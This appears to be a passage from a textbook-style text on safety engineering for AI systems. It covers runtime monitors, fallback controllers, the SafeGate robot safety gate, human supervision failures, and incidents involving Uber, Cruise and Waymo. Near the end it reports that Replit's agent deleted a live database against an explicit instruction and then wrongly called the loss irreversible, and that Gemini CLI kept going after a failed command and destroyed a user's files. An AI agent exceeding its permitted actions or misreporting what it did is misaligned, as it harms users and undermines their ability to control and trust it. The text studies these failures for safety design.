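- p2 is the probability that the second safeguard fails when the first has failed from a cause that does not disable the second.

To derive the formula, suppose the first safeguard has failed. In a share b of such cases, the second is certain to fail too, which contributes b × 1. In the remaining share, 1 − b, the second fails with probability p2, which contributes (1 − b) × p2. The sum is the probability that the second safeguard fails once the first has failed, and multiplying it by p1 gives the probability that both fail.

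If the safeguards share no causes of failure, b is 0 and the formula reduces to the simple multiplication p1 × p2. If they share every cause, b is 1 and the result is p1, so the second safeguard adds nothing. When b is much larger than p2, the result is close to p1 × b. Making the second safeguard more reliable then hardly helps, and designers gain more by removing shared causes. For the two cut-offs on one power supply, b was about a tenth.

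Engineers have to measure p2, the probability that the second safeguard fails, in the situations where the first one fails. For example, a pedestrian half hidden behind a van is hard for almost any sensor to detect, so a second sensor is more likely to miss the pedestrian too. A test on clear roads would underestimate p2.

Estimating b is even harder. The engineers who analysed the Air Force's relief valves calculated a low probability that both would fail at the same time. They had not considered a wiring error that would keep the operator from opening the second valve, and nobody could have estimated its probability. Bloomfield and Rushby think tests can justify modest confidence that two components fail independently, or reveal signs that they do not, but they see no feasible way to show independence to the standard that severe hazards require.

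### Guarding an AI component with a simpler one

Bloomfield and Rushby use these limits to argue for relying on AI components as little as possible. Severe failures have to be very rare. Aircraft engineers, for example, aim for around one fatal accident in a billion hours. That is about 114,000 years, so nobody can demonstrate such a rate by testing alone. Engineers of conventional systems make up the difference by understanding in detail how a system works and checking that its design meets its requirements. Nobody understands a large learned model well enough to do this, so designers should surround it with simpler components that they can check.

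Such a component is often a run-time monitor, which checks safety constraints while the system operates. Engineers then have to show that the monitor will detect a violation in time and that the response will keep the system safe, rather than prove in advance that the AI component will behave safely in every situation.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain area. An AI component flies it, while a conventional navigation system tracks its position. If the aircraft is about to leave the area, a conventional guidance system takes over. The guidance system is a fallback controller, a simpler controller that has to keep the aircraft safe but not complete its mission. The aircraft should stay inside the area however badly the AI component flies.

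The monitor has to act early enough for the fallback controller to succeed. An aircraft that flies at 30 metres a second and takes ten seconds to turn covers 300 metres in that time, so the monitor must intervene at least that far from the boundary. A wider margin is safer but leaves less room for useful flying. The designers must also choose the right constraint, because an aircraft can stay inside its area and still hit another aircraft.

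Nuclear power plants often layer their systems, with one to run the plant efficiently, another to intervene if conditions approach a limit, and a third to shut the reactor down. Engineers base the safety claim on the shutdown system and check it most thoroughly. The middle system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the same arrangement for AI, with AI components in the outer layers and a conventional system as the last layer.

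Applications without machinery can use similar checks when a program can verify the model's output. If a model proposes a staff rota, ordinary software can confirm that no nurse works two shifts in a row, regardless of how the model produced the rota. However, the check depends on accurate data. If the staff records are out of date, a rota can pass while including a nurse who left last month.

### The problem of perception

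The main difficulty with Bloomfield and Rushby's approach is that many monitors depend on information about the system's surroundings. In a self-driving car, conventional software can use the physics of braking to check whether a planned manoeuvre leaves enough room. But it usually gets the positions of other road users from an AI component that interprets camera, radar and laser data. If that component misses a pedestrian, the monitor checks the manoeuvre against a road that appears empty and approves it.

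| Source of the monitor's information | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The AI component's own perception | The monitor can check complex manoeuvres | A pedestrian the AI component misses is missing from the check too |
| A second AI perception system with different sensors or training | It may detect what the first one misses | Nobody can show how rarely both fail together, and disagreements cause false alarms |
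| Simple sensors and conventional software | Engineers can check the software thoroughly | It recognises fewer dangers and often responds late and abruptly |

Automatic emergency braking shows the limits of the simple solution. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against side collisions at junctions. Some of these systems themselves use machine learning. A US study sorted accidents with human drivers into 37 categories. Hard braking does not prevent all of these, and it can cause an accident if another car is close behind.

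Combining layers may work better. Suppose a car's main AI system classifies an object ahead as an empty cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A conventional backup would detect an obstruction at the last moment and brake hard. A second AI system, designed only for safety, could treat the object as an unknown obstacle and change lanes well before that. Bloomfield and Rushby would use this second system only to make emergency braking rarer and would not rely on it for the main safety claim.

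They also propose several conventional backups, each for a narrow set of conditions. In slow traffic, radar could trigger the brakes. On a motorway, a longer-range camera could slow the car. The car would need a reliable way to recognise which conditions it was in. These are proposals for research and design, and so far they rest more on argument than on evidence.

The argument is most convincing when a few simple measurements are enough to detect the hazard, as with the aircraft's position. In other cases, designers can sometimes change the task so that simple measurements are enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving a driverless shuttle its own isolated track, so that it no longer needs AI to recognise other traffic. Otherwise, designers have to improve the AI component as well as guard it, which Bloomfield and Rushby accept is necessary for a car on public roads.

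### Checks before a robot acts

Language models now turn spoken or written commands into programs for robots, which gives designers another place to intervene. They can check a command before the robot moves. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, built a system called SafeGate that does this in six steps:

1. A language model receives the command and descriptions of the surroundings, the user and the robot's abilities. It lists possible hazards, including harm that might follow after the task is finished.
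2. SafeGate matches each hazard to a template written by people, which states the conditions that would prevent it.
3. Fixed rules decide what happens next. They reject the command if a severe hazard is not preventable, and defer to a person if important information or a template is missing. Otherwise they authorise the command.
4. SafeGate combines the conditions from the templates into a contract for the task. Some must hold throughout, others must hold before a particular action, and others stop the robot.
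5. A program checks the robot's plan against the contract, step by step.
6. A monitor checks the same conditions while the robot works and halts it if it violates one.

Obi and colleagues tested the first three steps on 230 commands, of which 100 were unsafe, 83 were safe and most of the rest were ambiguous. They compared SafeGate with SELP and RoboGuard, two earlier systems that check robots against safety rules, and with two language models working alone. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all used GPT-4o.

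| System | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot defer |

Like SafeGate, the language models alone blocked every unsafe command, but SafeGate allowed far more of the safe ones. It was also safer than the older systems. SELP and RoboGuard could not ask for missing information, such as what was in the bottle when given the command "bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom".

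SafeGate's weak point may be ambiguous commands. It deferred only 28% of them, while GPT-4o on its own deferred 91%. Obi and colleagues think SafeGate could resolve many of the others by reasoning, but they also write that its deferrals need further work. A robot can save the user a question by guessing correctly, but it might bring bleach to a child if it guesses wrong.

SafeGate's blocking of all 100 unsafe commands is also weaker evidence than it looks. If it let through 3% of such commands, it would have about a 5% chance of blocking all 100. To show with 95% confidence that it lets through fewer than one in a thousand, it would have to block about 3,000 in a row. Bloomfield and Rushby would call even a rate of one in a thousand weak assurance.

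In a second test, set in a simulated home, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks, while RoboGuard authorised 28 of them. The test included no safe tasks, so a system that refused everything would have scored the same as SafeGate. Obi and colleagues also ran the later steps on a real robot, but reported the results only in general terms. They wrote the benchmark themselves, and nobody has yet shown how SafeGate performs on commands from ordinary households.

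SafeGate's rules, contract and monitor are conventional software, but they act only on hazards that the language model lists in the first step, so they miss any hazard it omits. The risk of missing a hazard has thus moved from the robot's perception of its surroundings to the model's list. Designers could reduce this dependence by adding a few fixed limits that apply to every task, such as caps on speed or force.

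### Warnings and procedures

Most versions of the order place warnings and procedures after engineered controls, because warnings and procedures work only if people act correctly. To benefit from a warning, a person has to notice it, understand it, believe it, know what to do and have enough time to do it. Leveson adds that people stop responding to warnings that appear too often or last too long.

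Requests for approval have the same problem. Suppose an AI agent asks a worker to approve 200 actions a day, and one in a thousand is harmful. The worker will see a harmful request about once every five working days. Clicking "approve" without reading saves time and will almost always be the right choice. Designers can make the requests more meaningful by removing those that the system can safely decide by itself.

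Procedures can also be changed quickly, but people easily forget them. They suit rare tasks that no machine can yet perform, but are a poor choice when one person must follow them perfectly thousands of times.

### People as supervisors

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with a person in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce the sensor record from the US crash investigation. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. The laser sensor's classification then switched between "vehicle" and "other", and later between "bicycle" and "unknown". Because the classification kept changing, the car never correctly predicted her path.

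The car was travelling at about 70 kilometres an hour and was more than 100 metres away when it first detected Herzberg. An attentive driver could have stopped from that speed in about 55 metres on a dry road, assuming 1.5 seconds to react. But she was crossing in the dark, so a driver would probably have seen her later than the radar did.

The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had been looking at a mobile phone and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for supervising its test drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to become complacent when the automation worked well. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the test system was driving. This left the driver, whose job gave her almost nothing to do, as the last safeguard against perception errors.

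Dobbe takes from Leveson the lesson that operator error is a product of the operator's work environment. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983 as the "ironies of automation". Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask the same people to watch the machine and take over when it cannot handle a situation. People are bad at watching for rare events, and they lose the skill to intervene because the machine now does the work that kept them in practice.

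Recent medical studies have found both problems with AI. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, they did so only about 20% of the time. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

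These figures also show why p2 must be measured in cases where the first safeguard fails. The inexperienced radiologists' error rate was 20% when the suggestions were right but 80% when they were wrong, which is when a hospital needs radiologists to catch the mistake. The experiment included far more wrong suggestions than a good system would make, so radiologists in practice might trust the system even more.

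In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined whether doctors had lost skill at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations performed without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so differences between the patients or heavier workloads may explain part of the fall. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that doctors will perform as well when the AI is unavailable as they did before it was introduced.

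Attention and practice do not guarantee a correct decision either. In 1989, smoke filled the cabin of a British Midland aircraft after a fan blade broke in its left engine. Several instruments correctly indicated the left engine, but the pilots knew that cabin air in earlier models came from the right engine, so they shut that one down. The damaged engine later failed, and 47 people died in the crash near Kegworth. Bloomfield and Rushby use the case to argue that people and machines need compatible pictures of the situation. They think this will be especially hard with AI, which perceives the world differently from its supervisors.

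Laws and company policies still often require human oversight. Dobbe cites research by Amba Kak and Ben Green, who warn that such oversight can become a rubber stamp for harmful systems. It may also shift blame to front-line workers who have little control over what went wrong. A manufacturer that lists "human supervision" as a control should therefore have to show that the supervisor has enough information, time, skill and authority to stop the system.

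Designers can help people supervise well. Leveson recommends carrying out critical operations in small steps, with feedback after each, so that people can correct a mistake before it does much damage. She also suggests reducing time pressure and providing decision aids. For the hospital's medication assistant, the doctor could enter an expected dose before seeing the model's draft, so that the draft could not influence the doctor's first judgement. This would take longer, so the hospital might require it only for the most dangerous drugs.

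The hospital can also test its supervisors as engineers test an idle sensor. It could occasionally insert a draft with a known error and record whether the doctor notices, while software stops the order from reaching the pharmacy. If doctors miss three in ten of these drafts, the hospital has a realistic estimate of p2 for errors of that kind. The tests also give doctors practice at finding errors as the model improves and real errors become rarer.

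## Recovering a safe state and minimising damage

Even good controls sometimes fail. Leveson warns designers not to assume that other protection, or software that "never fails", will prevent a hazard from ever arising. If one does arise, people and machines may still be able to return the system to a safe state before a loss occurs. If there isn't enough time, the only option left is to try to limit the loss.

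Suppose the child in the hospital example receives the drug through a pump over one hour. Because of the wrong weight, the pump will deliver 440 milligrams instead of 200. It reaches the correct dose after about 27 minutes. If a nurse stops the pump before then, the child will have received the drug too fast, but not too much of it, and will probably be unharmed. After an hour, stopping the pump achieves nothing, and the staff need an antidote or an intensive care bed.

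Recovery works only if detecting the hazard, deciding what to do and doing it take less time than the hazard takes to cause a loss. If a nurse checks the pump every 20 minutes and needs five minutes to confirm the error and one to stop the pump, recovery takes up to 26 minutes, which is barely quick enough. If the nurse checks every 30 minutes, it takes up to 36 minutes, which is too slow.

Leveson advises designers to work out this point of no return in advance, so people know when to stop trying to recover and start limiting the damage. In an emergency they may have no time to diagnose the problem and invent a response, so they need procedures they have already practised. They also need to know how to tell a drill from a real warning.

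### Choosing a fallback state

Leveson lists five types of fallback state. The table adds an AI example of each and a condition that would make it a poor choice.

| Fallback | Example in an AI application | When it is a poor choice |
|---|---|---|
| Partial shutdown | The hospital's assistant still displays records but stops drafting orders | Staff do not notice that drafts are missing |
| Hold | A delivery drone hovers and waits | Its battery is nearly empty |
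| Emergency shutdown | A sorting machine stops completely | The machine needs power to stay safe |
| Manual or external control | A remote operator takes over a vehicle | Nobody is free to take over |
| Restart | A robot checks the position of its arm before it resumes work | It relies on positions stored before the stop |

Designers have to specify when and how the system should enter each state. Leveson's general rule is that hazardous states should be hard to enter and safe states easy. The return to normal work should also be quick, because people tend to bypass a protection system that delays them by an hour whenever it acts.

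Leveson distinguishes three kinds of stop. An emergency stop cuts all power, a production stop waits until the current task is complete, and a protection stop acts at once but may leave power on, because cutting it could cause damage. Software designers need the same distinction. Suppose an agent moves customer records between two databases by deleting each record from the old one and then writing it to the new one. If an operator kills the program between those steps, a record is lost. The designers could have the agent write each record before deleting it, or use a database transaction, which either completes all its steps or undoes them.

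A system that has crashed cannot report the failure, so engineers often use a watchdog timer. The system has to keep resetting the timer, and if it fails to, the timer triggers the fallback. Some fallbacks need no trigger. Early Apollo missions, for example, flew to the Moon on a path that would bring the spacecraft back to Earth if its engine failed to put it into lunar orbit.

Some fallbacks are destructive. Launch crews may have to blow up a rocket that has gone off course, because an uncontrolled rocket could do more harm than its debris. The explosives are also a hazard, since someone could set them off by mistake.

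### Containing a failure and limiting exposure

When designers cannot prevent a failure, they can sometimes choose what breaks. If a jet engine loses several fan blades, it may shake violently enough to destroy the wing. Engineers therefore design the mounting to break first, so that the engine falls away. Leveson calls this a designed failure path. Blowout panels similarly give an explosion a route out of the building that does less damage than bursting the walls.

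Containment keeps harm within a limited area, as the vessel around a nuclear reactor does. Designers can also put distance between a hazard and people, but Leveson notes that such isolation is very hard to maintain over time. An AI application that a company restricts to a test group can similarly lose its isolation as colleagues share access to it.

Designers can also shorten the time during which the hazard can exist. A missile crew can leave a warhead unarmed until it is near its target. Similarly, a purchasing agent could have permission to pay only while it handles an approved order. If it has that permission for ten minutes a day instead of all day, an attacker who takes control of it at a random moment is 144 times less likely to be able to spend money immediately. The advantage shrinks if the attacker can wait for the next order.

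Leveson also recommends that a system start in a safe state and require a deliberate change to leave it. The software that shuts down a nuclear plant, for instance, keeps its variables set to "shut down" until there are grounds to change them. An agent that treats a missing reply as approval goes against this recommendation because it proceeds by default.

### The Cruise collision

The right fallback for a self-driving car depends on the situation. When the car cannot continue normally, its software tries to reach a "minimal risk condition", often by pulling over and stopping. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that this is a stable, stopped condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash, and that despite its name it need not be the least risky option.

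On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at about 30 kilometres an hour, ran over her and stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about six metres at up to 12 kilometres an hour.

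Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate and published its main findings. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it directed the car to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error also contributed, because the car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move. According to Koopman, Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. As at the English chemical reactor, the parts worked as specified, but the specification did not suit the situation.

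The car might have continued for up to 30 metres, but it stopped earlier because its software detected a slipping wheel. The software never identified the woman underneath as the cause. Remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over.

Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them, and that no car should move after such a collision until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone who may be underneath. I​t makes sense to wait because moving the car can make a survivable injury fatal, whereas leaving it in place blocks a lane for a few minutes. Koopman suspects that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of the way quickly.

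In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. According to NHTSA's *Investigation* (2025), Cruise told the US road safety regulator that the car would have stayed where it was with the updated software. The update corrected the choice of fallback without requiring the car to recognise a person trapped underneath.

The emergency response also went badly. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors did. In a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel (Cruise, 2024), at least one person said that staff had abandoned the company's written response plan because it was "too manually intensive". Koopman recommends practising the response regularly, which the investigation reports do not mention. Cruise commissioned both reports and redacted parts of Exponent's, so they may favour the company.

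### The San Francisco power failure

Two years later, cars in the same city caused trouble by standing still. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Cars operated by Waymo, Google's sister company, treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they also ask a remote worker for confirmation and wait for the answer before going.

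Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the outage produced so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog built up. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

Waymo (2026) reported to California's transport regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area for at least part of the time between noon and 11 pm. They managed for several hours, but from around 5 pm the requests far exceeded their usual number. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes later. The cars recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they appeared to need outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car then drove on by itself, and workers had to retrieve the others. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion.

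A small excess of requests can cause long delays. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 40 a minute. If 50 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request will wait seven and a half minutes for an answer. A fallback that works for one car can therefore fail for a fleet. The power cut was a common cause that made many cars need the same few people at once.

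Waymo said it knew of two cases in which emergency crews had moved a car themselves. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a company representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles. The robotaxis also blocked one another. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that operators may have to free particular cars before others can move, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

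Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage also disrupted mobile networks, which remote assistance may depend on. Koopman told Roy (2025), in *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, "If this had been an earthquake, it would have been a problem." He and another automation expert, Missy Cummings, want operators to meet extra requirements once their fleets pass a certain size.

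Waymo now has an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and it can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests for help. These changes address power cuts but may do little if something else, such as smoke or flooding, leaves hundreds of cars needing help at once. The cars also need a fallback for when no human responds, such as slowly leaving the junction and parking at the kerb if the way is clear.

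That fallback resembles the manoeuvre that injured the pedestrian in 2023. Pulling over is reasonable for a car that has been waiting at a dark junction and has touched nothing, but not for one that has just hit something it cannot identify. Designers therefore have to base the choice between pulling over and staying put on facts the car can establish reliably. If the car may have hit something, it should not move, even if the software cannot identify what it hit.

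### When cutting power makes a robot fall

On most factory machines, the emergency stop button cuts the power and the machine comes to rest. A walking humanoid robot needs power to keep its balance, so the same button would make it fall, possibly onto the person who pressed it.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup at Siemens in which a small humanoid, the Unitree G1, picked up and put down a small cube in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain guarded the open side. If someone crossed it or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller wirelessly commanded the robot to come to a balanced standstill. The robot also had to stand still if it lost the signal, and it could resume work only after a person reset the system.

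Ding and colleagues could assess the equipment outside the robot with established methods. In a Siemens reference design for an ordinary emergency stop, the parts that detect and process a stop request fail dangerously about six times in a billion hours. Two switches then cut the power, and engineers can calculate their failure rate as well. The humanoid has no such switches, so its response to a stop request depends on its balancing software, which has no certified failure rate.

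The usual stop categories do not fit well either. Category 0 cuts power immediately, category 1 cuts it only after the machine has stopped, and category 2 leaves it on after the stop. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their robot's stop to category 1, but a robot that needs power to remain standing seems closer to category 2. They leave the final classification open until someone examines how the robot stops and whether it eventually loses power.

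Keeping power on does not guarantee a safe stop, because a robot caught in the middle of a step may already be unable to recover its balance. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, turn this point of no return into something engineers can estimate. For each state x of the robot, including its posture and movement, they define:

V(x) = the probability that a stop triggered in state x succeeds

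A stop succeeds if the robot reaches a stable standing posture within a time limit without falling, hitting anything forbidden or bending a joint too far. The designers choose a threshold, α, and count a state x as safe to stop from if V(x), the probability that a stop from x succeeds, is at least α. With α at 0.99, a state can qualify even if one in a hundred stops from it would fail. A higher threshold allows fewer failures but interrupts the robot's work more often.

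Sun and colleagues used simulations to estimate V(x), because making a real robot fall thousands of times would be impractical. They recorded states from the robot's normal work, recreated them in simulation and triggered a stop from each. They trained a neural network on the results to estimate V(x), and ran more simulations near the boundary between success and failure, where the network made most of its mistakes. While the robot works, the network can trigger a stop before the robot crosses that boundary.

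Which states count as safe depends on the stopping program. It also depends on the task, because the network learned from states that occur during that task. Sun and colleagues transferred their network to a real G1, but Ding and colleagues, some of whom worked on both studies, point out that the network provides a probability, not a guarantee that a certifier could accept. The worst error is to classify a state as safe when the robot would fall.

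Standards bodies are only starting to deal with such robots. IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable without active balancing. According to a proposal published by BSI, Britain's standards body, the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing robots, and the industrial-robot standard does not cover the risks of moving around. ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1 to fill this gap. The draft applies to robots on legs or wheels that could become unstable without power, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A second part will cover how companies integrate the robots into their workplaces. The first part was still a committee draft in mid-2026, so manufacturers cannot yet use it to certify a stop.

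Until they can, distance can protect people even if the robot loses its balance. To work out how far from a machine to place a light curtain, engineers multiply a person's walking speed by the time the machine takes to stop, then add a margin. If a person walks at 1.6 metres a second and a robot takes one second to stop, the curtain must be at least 1.6 metres away. For a humanoid, designers should also add the distance it could reach by falling, which for a G1 is roughly its height of 1.3 metres. A robot on a wide wheeled base would not need this extra space if it stays stable without power.

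### Limiting the damage from software agents

A software agent can act faster than people can respond. Designers can limit the damage by making its actions reversible and restricting how many it can take before someone notices a problem.

| Measure | How it limits the loss | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible actions | Deleted files stay in a bin for 30 days | The agent can also empty the bin |
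| Narrow permissions | The agent can change only one project's files | Other projects depend on those files |
| Spending and rate limits | The payment system refuses further payments | One permitted payment is already too large |
| Backups | Staff restore an earlier copy | The same mistake destroys the copy |
| Staged release | A new version reaches a few customers first | The problem is too rare to appear among them |

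If an agent that approves refunds goes wrong, the loss is roughly the number of refunds per hour, times the hours until someone stops the agent, times the amount of each refund. At 2,000 refunds an hour, three hours and $50 each, the company loses $300,000. With a limit of 20 refunds an hour, it loses $3,000. A daily spending limit of $1,000 would cap each day's loss even if nobody noticed the problem. The payment system itself has to enforce these limits. The company must also be able to raise them quickly, for example after a product recall, when many customers are owed refunds.

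Backups limit the loss to whatever people have added since the last copy. If a company copies its database every night, it can lose up to a day's work. The agent should have no permission to change or delete the copies, because otherwise one mistake can destroy both the data and the backups. Staff should also practise restoring data, since a backup that nobody has restored may turn out to be incomplete.

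A staged release needs enough users and time at each stage to reveal faults. If a fault affects one customer in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 customers has about a 90% chance of missing it. The trial still protects the company from common faults, and later stages should grow gradually enough to catch rarer ones.

Some actions, such as disclosing a customer's medical history to a stranger, cannot be reversed the way a deleted file can be restored. Designers can delay such actions, for instance by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes, so that someone has time to stop them. After a disclosure, the company can only revoke passwords, cut off access and warn the people affected.

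### Two cases of lost data

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs programs for users. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

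The ban on changes was only an instruction, and the agent's permissions still allowed it to delete the live data. Replit also did not automatically separate the development database from the live one. Masad announced that the company was introducing this separation and a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. With a separate development database, the same mistake would have affected only test data.

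The agent's replies wrongly described the deletion as irreversible, but Lemkin tried to restore the data from the backup and succeeded. If he had relied on those replies, he might not have tried. Information about whether recovery is possible should therefore come from the backup system, not from the agent that caused the damage.

The same month, a user named Anuraag Gupta lost files while trying Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent that runs commands on the user's computer. He had asked it to move a folder's contents into a new folder. By his reconstruction, the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. On Windows, each move command then renamed a file to the missing folder's name and overwrote the previous file, so only the last one survived.

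The missing feedback is similar to the problem with the Air Force's relief valve. The agent should have checked that the folder existed before moving anything. Even without that check, it could have copied the files, confirmed that the copies were complete and only then deleted the originals. If a command had failed, Gupta would still have had all his files, though the folder would have been untidy.

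## Comparing designs and weighing the trade-offs

Designers who have worked through the three stages usually have several possible designs for the same task. Each design leaves some hazards in place and may add others. For Leveson's tile-processing robot, which could tip over when it extended its arm, every remedy for one hazard affects another.

### The tile-processing robot

The robot was itself meant to remove a hazard. Between flights, workers had to inject a toxic waterproofing chemical into about 17,000 tiles on the Shuttle's underside, because wet tiles would have made the spacecraft too heavy. The job took about 240 hours, and the workers wore heavy suits and respirators to protect themselves from the chemical. A robot would keep them away from it, but the robot could fall over or hit other people working nearby in a crowded hall.

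Leveson supposes that a base 2.5 metres long would keep the robot from tipping forwards or backwards. The robot must fit through 1.1-metre doors, so only a heavy base or legs that extend to the side can keep it from tipping sideways.

Legs would let the robot stay upright with a lighter base, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the arm and its tools weigh 100 kilograms, and their weight acts 1.55 metres to one side of the robot's centre line. The edge of the base is 0.55 metres from that line, so the weight acts one metre beyond the edge. To keep the robot upright, the base must weigh at least 100 × 1 / 0.55 = 182 kilograms, before any safety margin. If legs move the edge of support out to 1.05 metres, the weight acts only half a metre beyond it, and 100 × 0.5 / 1.05 = 48 kilograms is enough. The whole robot then weighs 148 kilograms instead of 282, so at the same speed it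 would hit a person with about half the energy.

The legs create two new hazards, however, so they need the two interlocks. One keeps the arm stowed until the legs are extended, and the other keeps the base still until the legs are retracted. Leveson also derives more detailed constraints, for example that the legs must not stop halfway and must not retract until the arm is fully stowed.

A heavy base needs no such rules, because its weight keeps the robot upright without sensors or commands. The designers therefore have to choose between a heavier robot that does more harm whenever it hits someone and a lighter one that stays upright only if its controls work.

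As Leveson advises, the designers can still return to the heavy base if the legs turn out worse. This is easier if they wrote down why they rejected the base. If they rejected it because it endangered people nearby, that reason would no longer apply once the robot worked at night in an empty hall.

Design options that are rejected at first can become impractical later. The Space Shuttle's designers decided early on not to include a crew escape system. The idea came up again after the losses of Challenger and Columbia, but both times there was no longer a cost-effective way to add one.

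### Comparing designs before anyone can measure them

Leveson thinks ranking the hazards by severity is enough for the tile robot, since nobody can know their likelihood at that stage. Projects with many candidate designs need more than a severity ranking. In a study for NASA, Nicolas Dulac and others had to compare hundreds of possible plans for human space exploration, most of which relied on new technology and software.

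The engineers replaced likelihood with "mitigation potential", a judgement of how well designers could eliminate or control each hazard and at what cost. One hazard was that a nuclear reactor on a planet's surface might overheat, which could cut off the crew's power and expose them to radiation. One measure was to do without nuclear power, at a medium cost. The engineers gave it a high rating because it would eliminate the hazard. The other was a backup power supply, at a high cost, which they gave the lowest rating because it would only limit the damage.

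Dulac and the others then combined severity and mitigation potential into one score for each plan. Plans that sent heavy equipment to Mars ahead of the crew did well, partly because the equipment could be tested before anyone depended on it, but they also required all the modules to land close together. Leveson admits that reducing such considerations to a number is not ideal, and she sees the score as a way to narrow hundreds of plans to a few that engineers can examine properly. The ratings are still expert opinions, and a high rating for mitigation potential does not mean that anyone has put the controls in place.

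Leveson used another approach for new software tools in air traffic control. Because the existing system was very safe, she rated how likely each tool was to make it less safe. Her criteria included whether a tool would reduce safety margins, weaken controllers' awareness of the traffic, introduce new kinds of failure or disable an existing safeguard. She also considered whether controllers would keep the skills they needed to take over from the tool. A hospital could use these criteria before giving doctors a medication assistant, since the assistant might weaken several checks in its current process for ordering drugs.

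### A delivery robot in five versions

Once designers have figures, they can calculate how often each design would lead to a hazard. Suppose a hospital wants a 200-kilogram robot to carry linen and meals. A thousand times a year, somebody is in its path and it has to stop or go round them. The hazard is that the robot drives towards a person it has not detected. The figures in the table are invented to illustrate the method.

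| Design | Calculation | Hazardous events a year | Energy of the moving robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector that misses 1 person in 1,000 | 1,000 × 0.001 | 1 | 225 joules |
| A second sensor that misses 1 in 100, with no shared causes | 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 | 0.01 | 225 joules |
| The same second sensor, but 5% of the detector's misses also blind it | 1,000 × 0.001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) | About 0.06 | 225 joules |
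| One detector and a separate corridor that staff enter 20 times a year | 20 × 0.001 | 0.02 | 225 joules |
| One detector and a speed of 0.5 metres a second instead of 1.5 | 1,000 × 0.001 | 1 | 25 joules |

The third row uses the formula for safeguards that share causes of failure. For instance, a patient lying on the floor might be below the view of both sensors. When the designers allow for such cases, the corridor is about three times as good as the second sensor, which would otherwise seem twice as good as the corridor.

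The corridor's advantage depends on how often people enter it. At about 60 entries a year, it would be no better than the second sensor. If one member of staff used it as a shortcut every day, the 365 entries would lead to about 0.37 hazardous events a year, six times as many as with the second sensor. The hospital can easily check the assumed number of entries by counting how often the door opens.

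The 5% is much harder to check. The two designs would be equally good if the cause of a detector miss also blinded the second sensor in only about 1% of cases. Engineers would need to observe a few hundred misses to tell 1% from 5%, which would take centuries with a robot that misses one person a year. They would have to provoke misses deliberately, for example by placing dummies on the floor or behind trolleys.

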